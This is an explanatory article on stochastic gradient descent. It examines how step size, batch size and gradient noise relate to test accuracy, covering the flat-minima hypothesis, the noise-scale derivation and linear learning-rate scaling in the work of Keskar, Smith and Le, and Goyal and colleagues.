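# Step size, gradient noise and test accuracy in stochastic gradient descent

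## The claim and the terms it uses

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. Training changes a network's weights, the many numbers its behaviour depends on, in small steps so that its answers on a set of examples improve. SGD computes each step from a small random sample of those examples. This takes less computation than using all of them, but it makes the step inexact, since another sample would have given a slightly different direction. This error is called gradient noise.

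Between 2016 and 2018, several groups reported that networks often did better on new data after training with noisier steps. Other researchers drew a tuning rule from these papers, which is that a network does well on new data only if its step size suits the noise. The rule matters for training speed because large samples let engineers spread the work over many machines. If large samples reduce accuracy, that limits how fast anyone can train. The rule also matters for comparing two networks, because researchers have to decide whether a fair comparison gives both the same step size or gives each its own.

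### How SGD changes the weights

Training starts from a loss, a number that is high when the network's answer on an example is bad. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope tells how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving every weight a little way against its slope therefore lowers the loss. SGD picks a random batch of B examples, averages their gradients, and applies this update:

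new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the batch)

The factor η is the step size, which many papers call the learning rate, and B is the batch size. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, put typical batch sizes at 32 to 512. When the batch contains all N training examples, the method is full-batch gradient descent, which uses the exact gradient of the training loss, without noise.

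An epoch is one pass through the training set, so it takes N/B updates. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.28 million training images. Ninety epochs take 450,000 updates at a batch size of 256 and about 14,000 at a batch size of 8,192. Two runs trained for the same number of epochs can therefore differ 32-fold in their number of weight updates, which complicates most comparisons between batch sizes.

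Practitioners usually add momentum, which updates the weights using a running total v of the gradients so far. At each step, v becomes m × v plus the new gradient, and the weights move by −η × v. The coefficient m is often 0.9. If the gradient stayed constant, v would approach 1/(1 − m) times that gradient, or ten times for m = 0.9. Momentum therefore acts much like a larger step size, η/(1 − m).

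Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network classifies correctly. Test accuracy is the same share for examples not used in training, and a network generalises well if its test accuracy is high. Large networks often classify nearly all their training examples correctly, so training accuracy may not distinguish a good run from a poor one. In the experiments of Keskar and colleagues, small and large batches both reached high training accuracy, but their test accuracy differed by up to about five percentage points. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call this difference in test accuracy between small-batch and large-batch training the generalisation gap. Other authors use the same phrase for the difference between training and test accuracy.

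### Sharp and flat minima

Training aims for a minimum, a setting of the weights from which every small move raises the loss. Minima differ in how quickly the loss rises around them. For a single weight at distance x from its minimum, with loss ½λx², the curvature is λ. Moving the weight 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 if λ = 1, which is a flat minimum, and by 0.5 if λ = 100, which is a sharp one.

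For many weights, the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, takes the place of λ. Its entries measure how the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction, is a common measure of sharpness. Some papers prefer the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) is one of them. Around the sharp minima that Keskar and colleagues examined, the loss rose steeply in only a small subspace, about 5% of the whole, and was fairly flat in most directions, so the usual drawing of a sharp minimum as a narrow valley can mislead.

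Curvature also limits the step size. With loss ½λx² the gradient is λx, so one step with the exact, noise-free gradient turns x into (1 − ηλ)x. The distance to the minimum shrinks only if η is below 2/λ, and above that limit it grows with each step. The limit is 2 at λ = 1 and 0.02 at λ = 100. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the same condition for many weights, with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian as λ, and add that in deep networks the curvature keeps changing during training.

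### Gradient noise and why it falls with batch size

Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a random batch and the gradient on the whole training set. It averages to zero over all possible batches, so it does not push the weights in any fixed direction. Its variance measures how large it typically is.

Suppose the gradients of single examples have variance σ² for one weight. The sum of B independent gradients has variance Bσ². The average is this sum divided by B, so its variance is Bσ²/B² = σ²/B. The standard deviation, the typical size of the error, falls more slowly, as 1/√B.

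Suppose the per-example gradients for one weight in a large dataset have mean 2 and variance 5, and η = 0.1. With B = 1, the update has mean −0.1 × 2 = −0.2 and standard deviation 0.1 × √5, or about 0.224, which is slightly larger than the size of the mean. With B = 4, the mean is still −0.2, but the variance of the averaged gradient is 5/4, so the standard deviation of the update falls to about 0.112. If the gradients followed a bell curve, about 19% of single-example updates would move the weight the wrong way, compared with about 4% of four-example updates. Real gradients come closer to a bell curve as the batch grows. For one randomly chosen weight at the start of training, Smith and Le found that the gradient distribution had two peaks over single examples, but a single peak and a slight skew over batches of 30.

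A network has many weights, so its gradient noise is described by a covariance matrix. The diagonal entries are the variances for individual weights, and each off-diagonal entry measures how much the errors for two weights vary together. The one-weight derivation carries over to this matrix. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows that the covariance for a batch of B independent examples is 1/B times the covariance for one example. In practice, programs usually draw each batch without repeats from a finite dataset. For that case, Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, include an extra factor of (1 − B/N), where N is the dataset size. This factor brings the noise to zero when the batch is the whole dataset. For a batch of 256 images out of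 1.28 million, it reduces the variance by 0.02%.

The division by B applies equally to every entry, so changing the batch size at fixed weights changes the size of the noise but not its shape. If the noise is ten times stronger in one direction than in another at B = 1, that ratio is the same at B = 1,000.

### What Neal and colleagues wrote, and which "Smith" they cited

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) state the rule briefly in an appendix to *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. They write that good test accuracy depends on a step size that corresponds well to the noise structure of SGD, citing "Keskar et al. (2017)" and "Smith et al. (2018)". They use this claim to justify tuning the step size separately for networks of different widths.

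The Keskar paper is the 2016 work on large batches, cited by the year of its conference version. "Smith" could refer to either of two related papers that Samuel Smith and Quoc Le wrote in 2017. The bibliography of Neal and colleagues shows that they cited Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, which also reached a conference a year later. That paper is mostly experimental. It reports that training schedules that lower the step size in stages can be replaced by ones that raise the batch size, with nearly the same test accuracy throughout training. For the theory of why this should work, it relies on the companion paper by Smith and Le, which defines a "noise scale" from the step size, the batch size and the size of the training set.

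None of this work tests the sentence quite as Neal and colleagues worded it. Keskar and colleagues compared batch sizes and did not study matching the step size to the noise. Smith and Le held the step size fixed and searched for the best batch size; they inferred from their theory that each batch size has a best step size. The most direct evidence in the two cited papers is a side experiment by Smith and colleagues, who kept the batch size constant, tried initial step sizes from 0.1 to 3.2, and found that test accuracy fell when the initial step size exceeded about 0.4. These experimenters varied the overall amount of noise without independently changing its shape, so "noise structure" is a broad phrase for what they changed. A later version of Neal and colleagues' paper also cites Jastrzębski and colleagues, who linked a higher ratio of step size to batch size with flatter minima and often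 better generalisation.

### Three strengths of the claim

The sentence could mean at least three things, and evidence for the mildest of them does little for the boldest.

The weakest version of the claim is that each batch size has a best step size, which few people dispute. Steps that are too small leave training unfinished, and steps that are too large overshoot. Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, call it a common observation that test accuracy at a fixed batch size drops rapidly above the best step size. Full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise, also breaks down when the step size is too large for the curvature, so a best step size can exist for reasons unrelated to noise.

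A stronger reading is that the best step size grows in proportion to the batch size, so doubling B doubles the best η. This is the linear scaling rule, and the one-weight example shows its appeal. If the gradients barely change along the way, four updates with B = 1 and η = 0.1 move the weight by −0.8 on average, and their variances add to give a standard deviation of 0.447. One update with B = 4 and η = 0.4 has the same mean and standard deviation.

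A rival rule multiplies the step size by the square root of the factor by which the batch size changes. With B = 4 it gives η = 0.2, and the standard deviation of one update stays at 0.224, as with B = 1. The weight then moves by −0.4, half as far as in the four small updates. According to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), Krizhevsky first proposed the square-root rule for SGD, and Goyal and colleagues later argued for the linear one.

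Recent measurements support the linear rule for SGD but not for every method. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports a search over 16 step sizes at each of eight batch sizes from 16 to 2,048. For SGD, the best step size grew as the batch size to the power 0.97, so doubling the batch nearly doubled it. For Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, the power was 0.585, so doubling the batch raised the best step size by only about half. Lavie and colleagues note that even for SGD, the best step size is proportional to the batch size only up to a point. The networks in this search also trained on a stream of new samples, with none repeated. In that setting, the best step size is largely the one that makes the network learn fastest, so the proportionality can hold whether or not noise improves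 generalisation.

The strongest form of the claim is that noise itself causes better generalisation. Showing this requires changing the noise while holding the rest of training fixed. Changing only the batch size doesn't achieve this, because at an equal number of epochs it also changes the number of updates. *Stochastic Gradient and Langevin Processes* (2019) comes closer. It injected extra noise into SGD until the noise covariance was eight times that of an ordinary run with the same step size, and test accuracy improved. In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) gave every batch size the same number of updates and still saw test accuracy fall at very large batch sizes.

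### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four explanations for why small batches and large steps so often went with better test accuracy:

- Gradient noise knocks the weights out of sharp minima, so they end up in flat ones, which do better on new data.
- One ratio, essentially step size divided by batch size, measures the noise that matters, and test accuracy peaks at some best value of it.
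- Large batches did worse because experimenters gave them too few updates and badly chosen step sizes.
- Large steps help by themselves, with or without noise, because they cannot settle where the curvature is too high.

The flat-minima and single-ratio explanations both hold only if gradient noise improves test accuracy. Noise could have no effect on accuracy if large-batch runs were just undertrained, or if the benefit comes from large steps. A mixture of these explanations is also possible. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the step size sets the sharpness at which full-batch training settles, and gradient noise lowers it further, by an amount that shrinks as the batch grows.

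## The view that gradient noise leads to flat minima

The flat-minima explanation is that gradient noise moves the weights towards flat minima, and that flat minima do better on new data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the mid-1990s, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, that flat minima do better on new data, without appealing to gradient noise. Keskar and colleagues added the claim about gradient noise two decades later, along with experiments that made the view popular.

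### Why a flat minimum might do better on new data

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber based their argument for flat minima on the number of bits needed to describe the weights. Weights at a sharp minimum have to be specified precisely, because a small rounding error raises the loss, while rough values are enough at a flat minimum. If the one-weight loss ½λx² is allowed to rise by 0.005, the weight can be off by 0.1 when λ = 1 but by only 0.01 when λ = 100. Ten times the precision takes log₂10, or about 3.3, extra bits per weight, or about 3,300 for a thousand such weights. According to the principle of minimum description length, a model that needs fewer bits should generalise better, because it can encode fewer chance details of the training set.

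To make this exact, they draw a box around the weights. The box's half-width along each weight is how far that weight can move, while all the others move too, before the training error exceeds a set tolerance. The description length is the sum of −log(half-width) over all weights, so a large box means a short description. Their training method minimises the training error plus a multiple of this sum.

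In one test they trained networks on 200 points, some with wrong labels, in a task where the lowest possible error rate is 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks exceeded that rate by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, while ten networks trained for flatness exceeded it by at most 0.25. The ordinary networks had kept adjusting to the mislabelled points. But the flatness penalty also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the lower error could be due to a simpler network as much as to a flatter minimum.

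The argument also depends on the data. Minima of the training error must lie close to weights that would do well on the full task, and the loss around those weights must not be sharp. *Flat Minima* (1997), the longer journal article on the method, defines a flat minimum as a large connected region where the error stays roughly constant. Weights in such a region can still do badly on the full task if the training set is unrepresentative.

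Keskar and colleagues give a simpler reason, which is that a network whose loss is very sensitive to its weights can have a low training loss and a high test loss. If the test loss has the same shape as the training loss but a slightly shifted minimum, the shift adds a hundred times as much to the test loss at λ = 100 as at λ = 1.

### Why noise would empty a sharp basin

Keskar and colleagues argue that gradient noise pushes the weights out of the basins of sharp minima, and that the weights keep moving until they reach a basin too flat for the noise to push them out. But noise of the same strength everywhere would have little of this effect.

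Near a one-weight minimum with curvature λ, each update multiplies the weight's displacement x from the minimum by 1 − ηλ and adds random noise with variance η²v/B, where v is the variance of single-example gradients. The curvature pulls the weight back while the noise pushes it away. If ηλ is small, the two balance when the variance of x is about ηv/(2Bλ). The average loss above the minimum is ½λ times this variance, or ηv/(4B), which does not depend on λ. If v were the same everywhere, this average would be the same in a sharp basin and a flat one.

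Gradient noise leads to flat basins because it is stronger where the curvature is higher. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) explain this relationship in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*. Close to a minimum, the average gradient is nearly zero, so the noise covariance depends only on how much the single-example gradients vary. A standard result in statistics relates that variation to the Hessian, which makes the covariance roughly the Hessian divided by the batch size B. In a three-layer network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, they found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of the two matrices.

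If v = λ, the variance of x is η/(2B) in both basins, but a sharp basin is narrower than a flat one with walls of the same height. With walls 0.05 high, η = 0.001 and B = 1, the weight typically strays about 0.022 from the minimum. The wall is 0.32 from the minimum (14 typical deviations) in the flat basin, where λ = 1, and 0.032 (1.4 deviations) in the sharp one, where λ = 100. The weight will therefore soon leave the sharp basin but almost never leave the flat one. With B = 100, the typical deviation falls to 0.0022, so the wall of the sharp basin is also 14 deviations away and the weight stays in whichever basin it first enters.

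Xie and colleagues derive the average time τ that SGD takes to leave a basin with many weights:

τ = (2π/|H_b|) × exp[(2BΔL/η) × (s/H_a + (1 − s)/|H_b|)]

Here ΔL is the height of the pass out of the basin, H_a and H_b are the curvatures along the escape route at the minimum and at the top of the pass, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. Doubling the batch size or halving the step size doubles the exponent, which squares the exponential factor. If noise of equal strength in every direction is instead added to full-batch descent, the curvature at the minimum appears only outside the exponential, and the preference for flat basins is much weaker.

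The derivation assumes that the noise is small, that the loss is close to quadratic at the minimum and at the pass, and that the weights settle into a steady distribution inside the basin before they leave. Xie and colleagues tested the formula on a ten-dimensional function and on small networks with two layers of ten units each, and the escape times matched it closely. Large networks early in training are far from meeting these assumptions.

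Other theorists get different escape times. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) allows the strength of the noise to vary with the weights, and in its formula the escape time still depends on flatness but no longer grows exponentially with the height of the loss barrier. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) reports the most direct demonstration of escape. The experiment ran full-batch descent almost to convergence at a sharp minimum, then switched to SGD with the same step size. Within ten steps, the weights had reached a region of high loss in every model tested. Full-batch descent had been stable at that step size, so the noise must have driven the weights out. The experiment does not establish where the weights would settle next or what test accuracy they would have there.

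Noise may also lower sharpness without a jump between basins. In the theory of *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, noise along the steepest direction makes the weights swing more widely across the valley. This strengthens a force that pushes the weights towards lower curvature. The drop in sharpness is proportional to the step size and to the variance of the noise in that direction. Experiments on several kinds of network agreed with the predicted dependence on batch size.

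*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) provides a counterexample, an exactly solvable model with many equally good minima, in which SGD drifts towards the ones where the gradient fluctuates least. When the random errors in the training labels are stronger in some directions than in others, those minima can be arbitrarily sharp, even though much flatter ones exist. Switching to full-batch descent stopped the drift, so the gradient noise caused it. According to a review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the bias can reverse in this way, but noise typically favours flat regions because it is usually aligned with curvature. It is therefore probably more accurate to say that SGD moves towards regions with little gradient noise, which in most networks are also flat.

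### What Keskar and colleagues measured

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks. F1 and F2 are fully connected, so every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. F1 was trained on MNIST and F2 on TIMIT, a set of speech recordings. The other four are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. C1 (shallow) and C2 (deep) were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. C3 and C4 have the same two designs but were trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

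The experimenters trained each network with batches of 256 and, separately, with batches of 10% of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR and about 72,000 examples for TIMIT). They used Adam for both batch sizes, ran every configuration five times from different random starting points, and continued each run until the loss stopped improving.

They measured sharpness by searching a small box around the final weights for the highest loss. In symbols, with f for the training loss and x for the weights, the sharpness is

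100 × [max f(x + y) − f(x)] / [1 + f(x)]

where the maximum is over all shifts y that move each weight x_i by at most ε(|x_i| + 1). With ε = 0.001, a weight of 0.5 can move by no more than 0.0015. The table gives averages over the five runs, with sharpness at this value of ε.

| Network | Data | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, 10% batch | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, 10% batch |
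|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| F2 | TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| C1 | CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| C2 | CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| C3 | CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| C4 | CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

For C2, whose training loss was close to zero, a sharpness of 925.32 means that a tiny shift of the weights can raise the loss by about 9. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. After small-batch training, the worst shift found raised the loss by less than 0.1. The search for these shifts ran for only ten iterations, so the true maxima may be higher.

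Large batches gave lower test accuracy and much higher sharpness in all six networks. A worst-case measure could exaggerate the difference if only a few directions are steep, so Keskar and colleagues repeated the search within 100 random directions. The sharpness values fell, but the large-batch minima were still sharper in every network. For C2, the values were 0.95 with small batches and 25.09 with large ones. Test accuracy also did not peak and then decline during training, as it does in ordinary overfitting.

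However, this measure of sharpness seems to be a poor predictor of how much accuracy a network loses when trained with large batches. Large-batch training made F1 about 170 times as sharp and lowered its accuracy by 0.22 points, while it made C4 about 33 times as sharp and lowered its accuracy by 5.27 points. The comparison isn't decisive, because these are different networks on different tasks, and networks make few errors on MNIST.

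### Thresholds, warm starts and distance travelled

If noise drives the weights out of sharp basins, there should be a batch size beyond which the noise is too weak to do so. Keskar and colleagues trained C1 and F2 for 100 epochs at a range of batch sizes and found that test accuracy fell steeply above a batch size of about 500 for C1 and about 15,000 for F2. Sharpness rose with batch size up to roughly these thresholds and then grew more slowly. The thresholds differ 30-fold, but they are about 1% of C1's training set and 2% of F2's.

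Keskar and colleagues used a warm-start experiment to test when the noise matters. They trained a network for 100 epochs with small batches of 0.25% of the training set and saved the weights after every epoch. From each set of saved weights, they then ran 100 epochs of large-batch training. Starting from the weights of the first few epochs brought no benefit, and the final minima were as sharp as without a warm start. When the starting weights came from beyond a certain epoch, large-batch training ended in flatter minima, with test accuracy comparable to that of small batches. Keskar and colleagues concluded that small-batch training first explores and then finds a flat basin, after which a large batch can finish the descent. Nocedal, one of the co-authors, drew the practical conclusion in a 2017 talk, *Stochastic Optimization Methods for Machine Learning*, that a method that starts noisy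 and gradually becomes more accurate "seems attractive".

Small-batch runs also ended 3 to 10 times as far from their starting point as large-batch runs. This fits an old suspicion that large-batch training converges to the nearest minimum. Keskar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear why the nearest minimum should be a bad one, and they propose sharpness as the reason. During training, the two kinds of run had similar sharpness while the loss was high. As the loss fell, sharpness rose rapidly in the large-batch run but stayed level and then declined in the small-batch run.

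In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version of the warm-start test. They trained a network on MNIST with plain SGD instead of Adam, and continued from saved points with full-batch descent, which moves to the bottom of the valley it starts in. Later starting points led to flatter valleys with lower test loss. Continuations from points saved after what they call the freezing time all misclassified nearly the same test images, a sign that SGD had stopped moving between valleys.

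They then varied the step size from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting. A higher ratio of step size to batch size delayed freezing and gave flatter final minima. Their simplified two-valley model suggests that noise favors flatter minima by delaying freezing. In the model, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley at any fixed moment, because the weights jump out of both valleys more easily. But it also keeps the weights mobile until later in training, when the preference is stronger. The results are good evidence that noise leads to flatness but weak evidence about accuracy, since test accuracy hardly varied on such an easy task.

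### What the design leaves open

Keskar and colleagues report no sweep of step sizes, yet B and η enter the exponent of the escape formula only as the ratio B/η. A batch 20 times larger should trap the weights, but making the step 20 times larger as well should free them again. The table therefore doesn't show whether large batches reduce accuracy at any step size or whether a better step size would have removed the loss. Adam also rescales each weight's step, so the simple calculation for SGD doesn't carry over directly. Large-batch runs with other optimisers, including SGD, gave similar results, but the paper reports no search for the best step size there either.

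The difference in the number of updates might also explain the accuracy gap. A batch of 10% of the training set allows ten updates per epoch, while a batch of 256 allows about 195 on CIFAR-10. Keskar and colleagues list too few updates among five possible causes of the gap, and training until the loss levels off partly addresses this. In the threshold experiment, however, every run lasted 100 epochs, so C1 received 10,000 updates at a batch size of 500 and only 1,000 at 5,000. Late warm starts likewise followed tens of thousands of small-batch updates, and a run with more updates has more opportunity to move far from its starting point. *Train longer, generalize better* attributes the gap to the shortage of updates.

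The evidence hardest to reconcile with the flat-minima view comes from the paper's own attempts to repair large-batch training. One attempt used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images to the training set, in this case mirrored, rotated by up to 10 degrees and shifted. With augmentation for both batch sizes, large batches had lower test accuracy than small batches on C1 (82.50% against 83.63%) and C3 (53.03% against 54.55%), but higher accuracy on C2 (90.26% against 89.82%) and C4 (65.88% against 63.05%). Yet the large-batch minima were still sharp, with sharpness values of 468.65 for C2 and 271.06 for C4. Augmentation had cut sharpness by between a third and two thirds, which a defender of the view could cite, but the large-batch minimum for C2 was still about 54 times as sharp as the small-batch minimum in the original experiment, even though the accuracy gap had gone.

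The other repair, conservative training, takes three Adam steps on each batch, with a penalty for moving far from the weights at the start of that batch. For F2 it raised large-batch test accuracy from 59.45% to 61.94%, while sharpness tripled from 310.64 to 928.40. A flatter minimum therefore cannot explain the improvement unless the box measure of flatness is wrong. It may well be, since some rescalings of a network's weights change its measured sharpness without changing its outputs.

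## The view that one ratio measures the noise that matters

The escape-time formula of Xie and colleagues depends on the batch size B and the step size η only through their ratio B/η, so a larger step can cancel the effect of a larger batch. The single-ratio explanation extends this idea from one basin to the whole of training. It holds that the two settings affect gradient noise only through their ratio, and that test accuracy is highest at some value of that ratio. If this is right, the large batches of Keskar and colleagues may have done worse because the step size was too small, and engineers could use large batches without losing accuracy by increasing the step size to match.

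### Deriving the noise scale

Smith and Le call this number the noise scale, g. They treated SGD as an approximation to a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes a quantity that moves continuously under a steady pull and random pushes. They derived g by requiring the SDE and SGD to produce equally large random movements.

For one weight, let v be the variance of its single-example gradients. The average gradient over a batch of B examples, drawn without replacement from N, has variance v(1/B − 1/N). The update multiplies this average by η, so the random part of the update has variance η²v(1/B − 1/N).

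Smith and Le then assume that the random part follows a bell curve. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent numbers approaches a bell curve if extreme values are rare. A mean and a variance describe a bell curve completely, so only the variance remains to be matched. They checked this assumption for one weight immediately after random initialisation, which gives little assurance about later stages of training.

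The SDE for a weight w is

dw/dt = −(slope of the total loss) + noise

The total loss is the sum over all N examples, so its slope is N times the average gradient. One SGD update moves the weight by −η times the average gradient, and the SDE covers the same distance in a time of η/N. The noise in the SDE adds variance gv per unit of time, which comes to gvη/N over one update. Setting this equal to the variance of the SGD update gives

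gvη/N = η²v(1/B − 1/N), so g = η(N/B − 1)

The variance v cancels, and with many weights the noise covariance matrix cancels in the same way. For full-batch descent g is zero, and when the batch is a small part of the training set g is close to ηN/B. The derivation doesn't require the weights to be near a minimum, because v can change as they move.

Momentum adds one factor. Because it acts much like a step size of η/(1 − m), the noise scale becomes

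g ≈ ηN/(B(1 − m))

Smith and Le reached the same result through the physics of a particle slowed by friction. Raising m from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles g, and doubling the batch size would restore it.

At about the same time, *Width of Minima Reached by Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2018) derived an SDE from the average loss instead of the total loss. In this equation, the strength of the noise depends on η/B and not on N. Physicists often call this ratio the temperature, because temperature sets the strength of random motion in similar equations. For a fixed training set, g and η/B carry the same information.

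The two measures differ when the training set grows. If the best value of g stays the same, ten times as much data calls for a batch ten times as large, whereas η/B does not depend on the size of the training set. The dynamics alone give no reason to prefer g, because the variance of the weight around a minimum with curvature λ is about ηv/(2Bλ), which does not depend on N. The prediction that the best batch size grows with the training set therefore also assumes that the best g is the same for small and large training sets.

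### When one large step can replace four small ones

The SDE treats time as continuous, but SGD takes discrete steps. In the one-weight example, one update with η = 0.4 and B = 4 had the same mean (−0.8) and standard deviation (0.447) as four updates with η = 0.1 and B = 1. They match only if the average gradient stays at 2 during the four small updates, which requires a loss with no curvature.

With a curvature of 0.1, the weight starts 20 from its minimum, and the four small updates move it by 0.788 on average, which is close to 0.8. With a curvature of 1, it starts 2 away, and the small updates move it by 0.688 on average because the gradient shrinks as the weight approaches the minimum. The standard deviation also falls, from 0.447 to 0.387. With a curvature of 10, the weight starts only 0.2 away. The first small update takes it to the minimum on average, while the single large update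 carries it 0.6 past the minimum, three times as far away as it started. More large updates would take it even further away, since a step size of 0.4 exceeds the stability limit of 2/λ = 0.2.

Two runs with the same ratio therefore train in nearly the same way only while the larger of their step sizes is well below the maximum the curvature allows. Within that range, the argument applies whether noise raises test accuracy, lowers it or has no effect on it.

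### A best batch size on MNIST

Smith and Le trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on 1,000 randomly chosen MNIST images to find out whether test accuracy peaks at a particular noise scale. With so few images, they could compare small batches with the full training set. They used a momentum coefficient of 0.9, a constant step size of 1 and no regularisation. They say they wanted a simple model with a generalisation gap rather than the best possible accuracy.

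With batches of 30, the network took longer to converge than with the full batch of 1,000, but after about a thousand updates its test accuracy was clearly higher. Smith and Le then tried batch sizes from 1 to 1,000. With batches smaller than about 10, the network could not train. After 10,000 updates, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. They argue that the gradient pulls the weights towards deep minima while the noise favours broad ones, and that accuracy is best when the two balance. They justify this balance with a Bayesian argument about how plausible each minimum is.

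Every run in this experiment made 10,000 updates, whatever its batch size, so too few updates cannot explain the lower accuracy of large batches. The full-batch run used each image 10,000 times, compared with about 300 times for the run with batches of 30.

Smith and Le next tested how the peak moves when the other settings change:

- **Step size.** They trained for 10,000/η updates, so that runs with different step sizes covered the same amount of SDE time. The best batch size grew in proportion to η over two orders of magnitude. The height of the peak stayed the same until η reached about 3 and then fell rapidly, which they attribute to jumps too large for the SDE to describe.
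- **Training-set size.** At η = 1, the best batch size grew in proportion to N once N exceeded about 20,000. The full MNIST training set has 60,000 images, so this trend covers at most a threefold range.
- **Momentum.** The best batch size grew roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − m), as the formula for g predicts.

The step-size result is the strongest evidence here. If something unrelated to noise, such as how much computation each update needs, determined the best batch size, there would be no reason to expect it to double when the step size doubled. The result for training-set size is weaker because it covers a narrow range and because every run had 10,000 updates, so the larger training sets received fewer epochs.

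How much noise helped depended on the training setup. When Smith and Le added L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, the gap between full-batch and small-batch training shrank significantly. Full-batch training with the penalty had slightly lower test accuracy than small-batch training without it, but also lower test loss. The penalty apparently provides part of the benefit of noise. The gap also shrank as the training set grew, and Smith and Le found no gap in linear models, whose loss has no sharp minima to avoid.

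These experiments fixed the step size and varied the batch size. *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* found the best noise scale both that way and by varying the step size at a fixed batch size. It trained 20 networks per setting on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), each for at least a set number of epochs and a set number of updates. The two searches gave closely matching noise scales and the same test accuracy, at least for networks without batch normalisation. However, the best noise scale changed with the width of the network.

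Smith and Le turned their findings into a tuning recipe. The engineer sets η = 0.1 and m = 0.9 and searches for the best batch size, then repeatedly triples both the batch size and the step size until accuracy on held-out data starts to fall. After that, the engineer triples the batch size while dividing 1 − m by three.

### The linear scaling rule on ImageNet

To keep g constant when the batch size is multiplied by k, the step size must also be multiplied by k. This is the linear scaling rule. Practitioners used it before anyone derived it from an SDE. In 2014, Krizhevsky justified the square-root rule in theory but used the linear rule in practice. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports that this lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, an early image network, by about 1% at a batch size of about 1,000. Batch sizes beyond 2,000 were difficult because training diverged at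 the larger step sizes.

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, took the rule much further. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs, starting from a standard setting of η = 0.1 and B = 256. They justify the rule by comparing k small steps with one large step, and they say it fails for very large batches and at the start of training, when the network changes so quickly that the gradient differs from one update to the next.

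They started training with warm-up, which raises the step size gradually from 0.1 to its full value over the first five epochs. With a batch of 8,192, the error on held-out images was 24.84% without warm-up and 23.74% with it, compared with 23.60% for the standard setting. The table shows the results for other step sizes. The errors are averages over five runs. The noise scale is calculated from the settings before the scheduled reductions in step size, with N = 1.28 million and m = 0.9.

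| Batch size | Step size | How the step size was chosen | Noise scale g | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | Standard setting | 5,000 | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Linear rule | 5,000 | 23.74% |
| 8,192 | 6.4 | Twice the linear rule | 10,000 | 24.05% |
| 8,192 | 1.6 | Half the linear rule | 2,500 | 24.27% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 | Square-root rule | 880 | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | Unchanged | 160 | 41.67% |
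| 16,384 | 6.4 | Linear rule | 5,000 | 24.79% |

The linear rule was clearly the best of the three at a batch size of 8,192. Goyal and colleagues could cut a training run from 29 hours on eight graphics processors to one hour on 256.

Goyal and colleagues' conclusion differed from Smith and Le's. After about 20 epochs, the training error at a batch size of 8,192 closely matched that of the standard setting. Where the final error was worse, as at 16,384 or without warm-up, the training error was worse too. They concluded that large batches make ImageNet harder to optimise but, up to that size, do not make the network generalise worse.

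These results therefore support only part of the single-ratio view. Runs with equal ratios trained similarly over a 32-fold range of batch sizes, as the SDE predicts. But the poor results at low noise scales don't show that noise is useful. Every run lasted 90 epochs, so a batch size of 8,192 allowed only about 14,000 updates, and at η = 0.1 these were far too small to finish training. At a batch size of 256, which allowed 32 times as many updates, halving the step size raised the error by only 0.32 points, and doubling it raised the error by 0.08 points.

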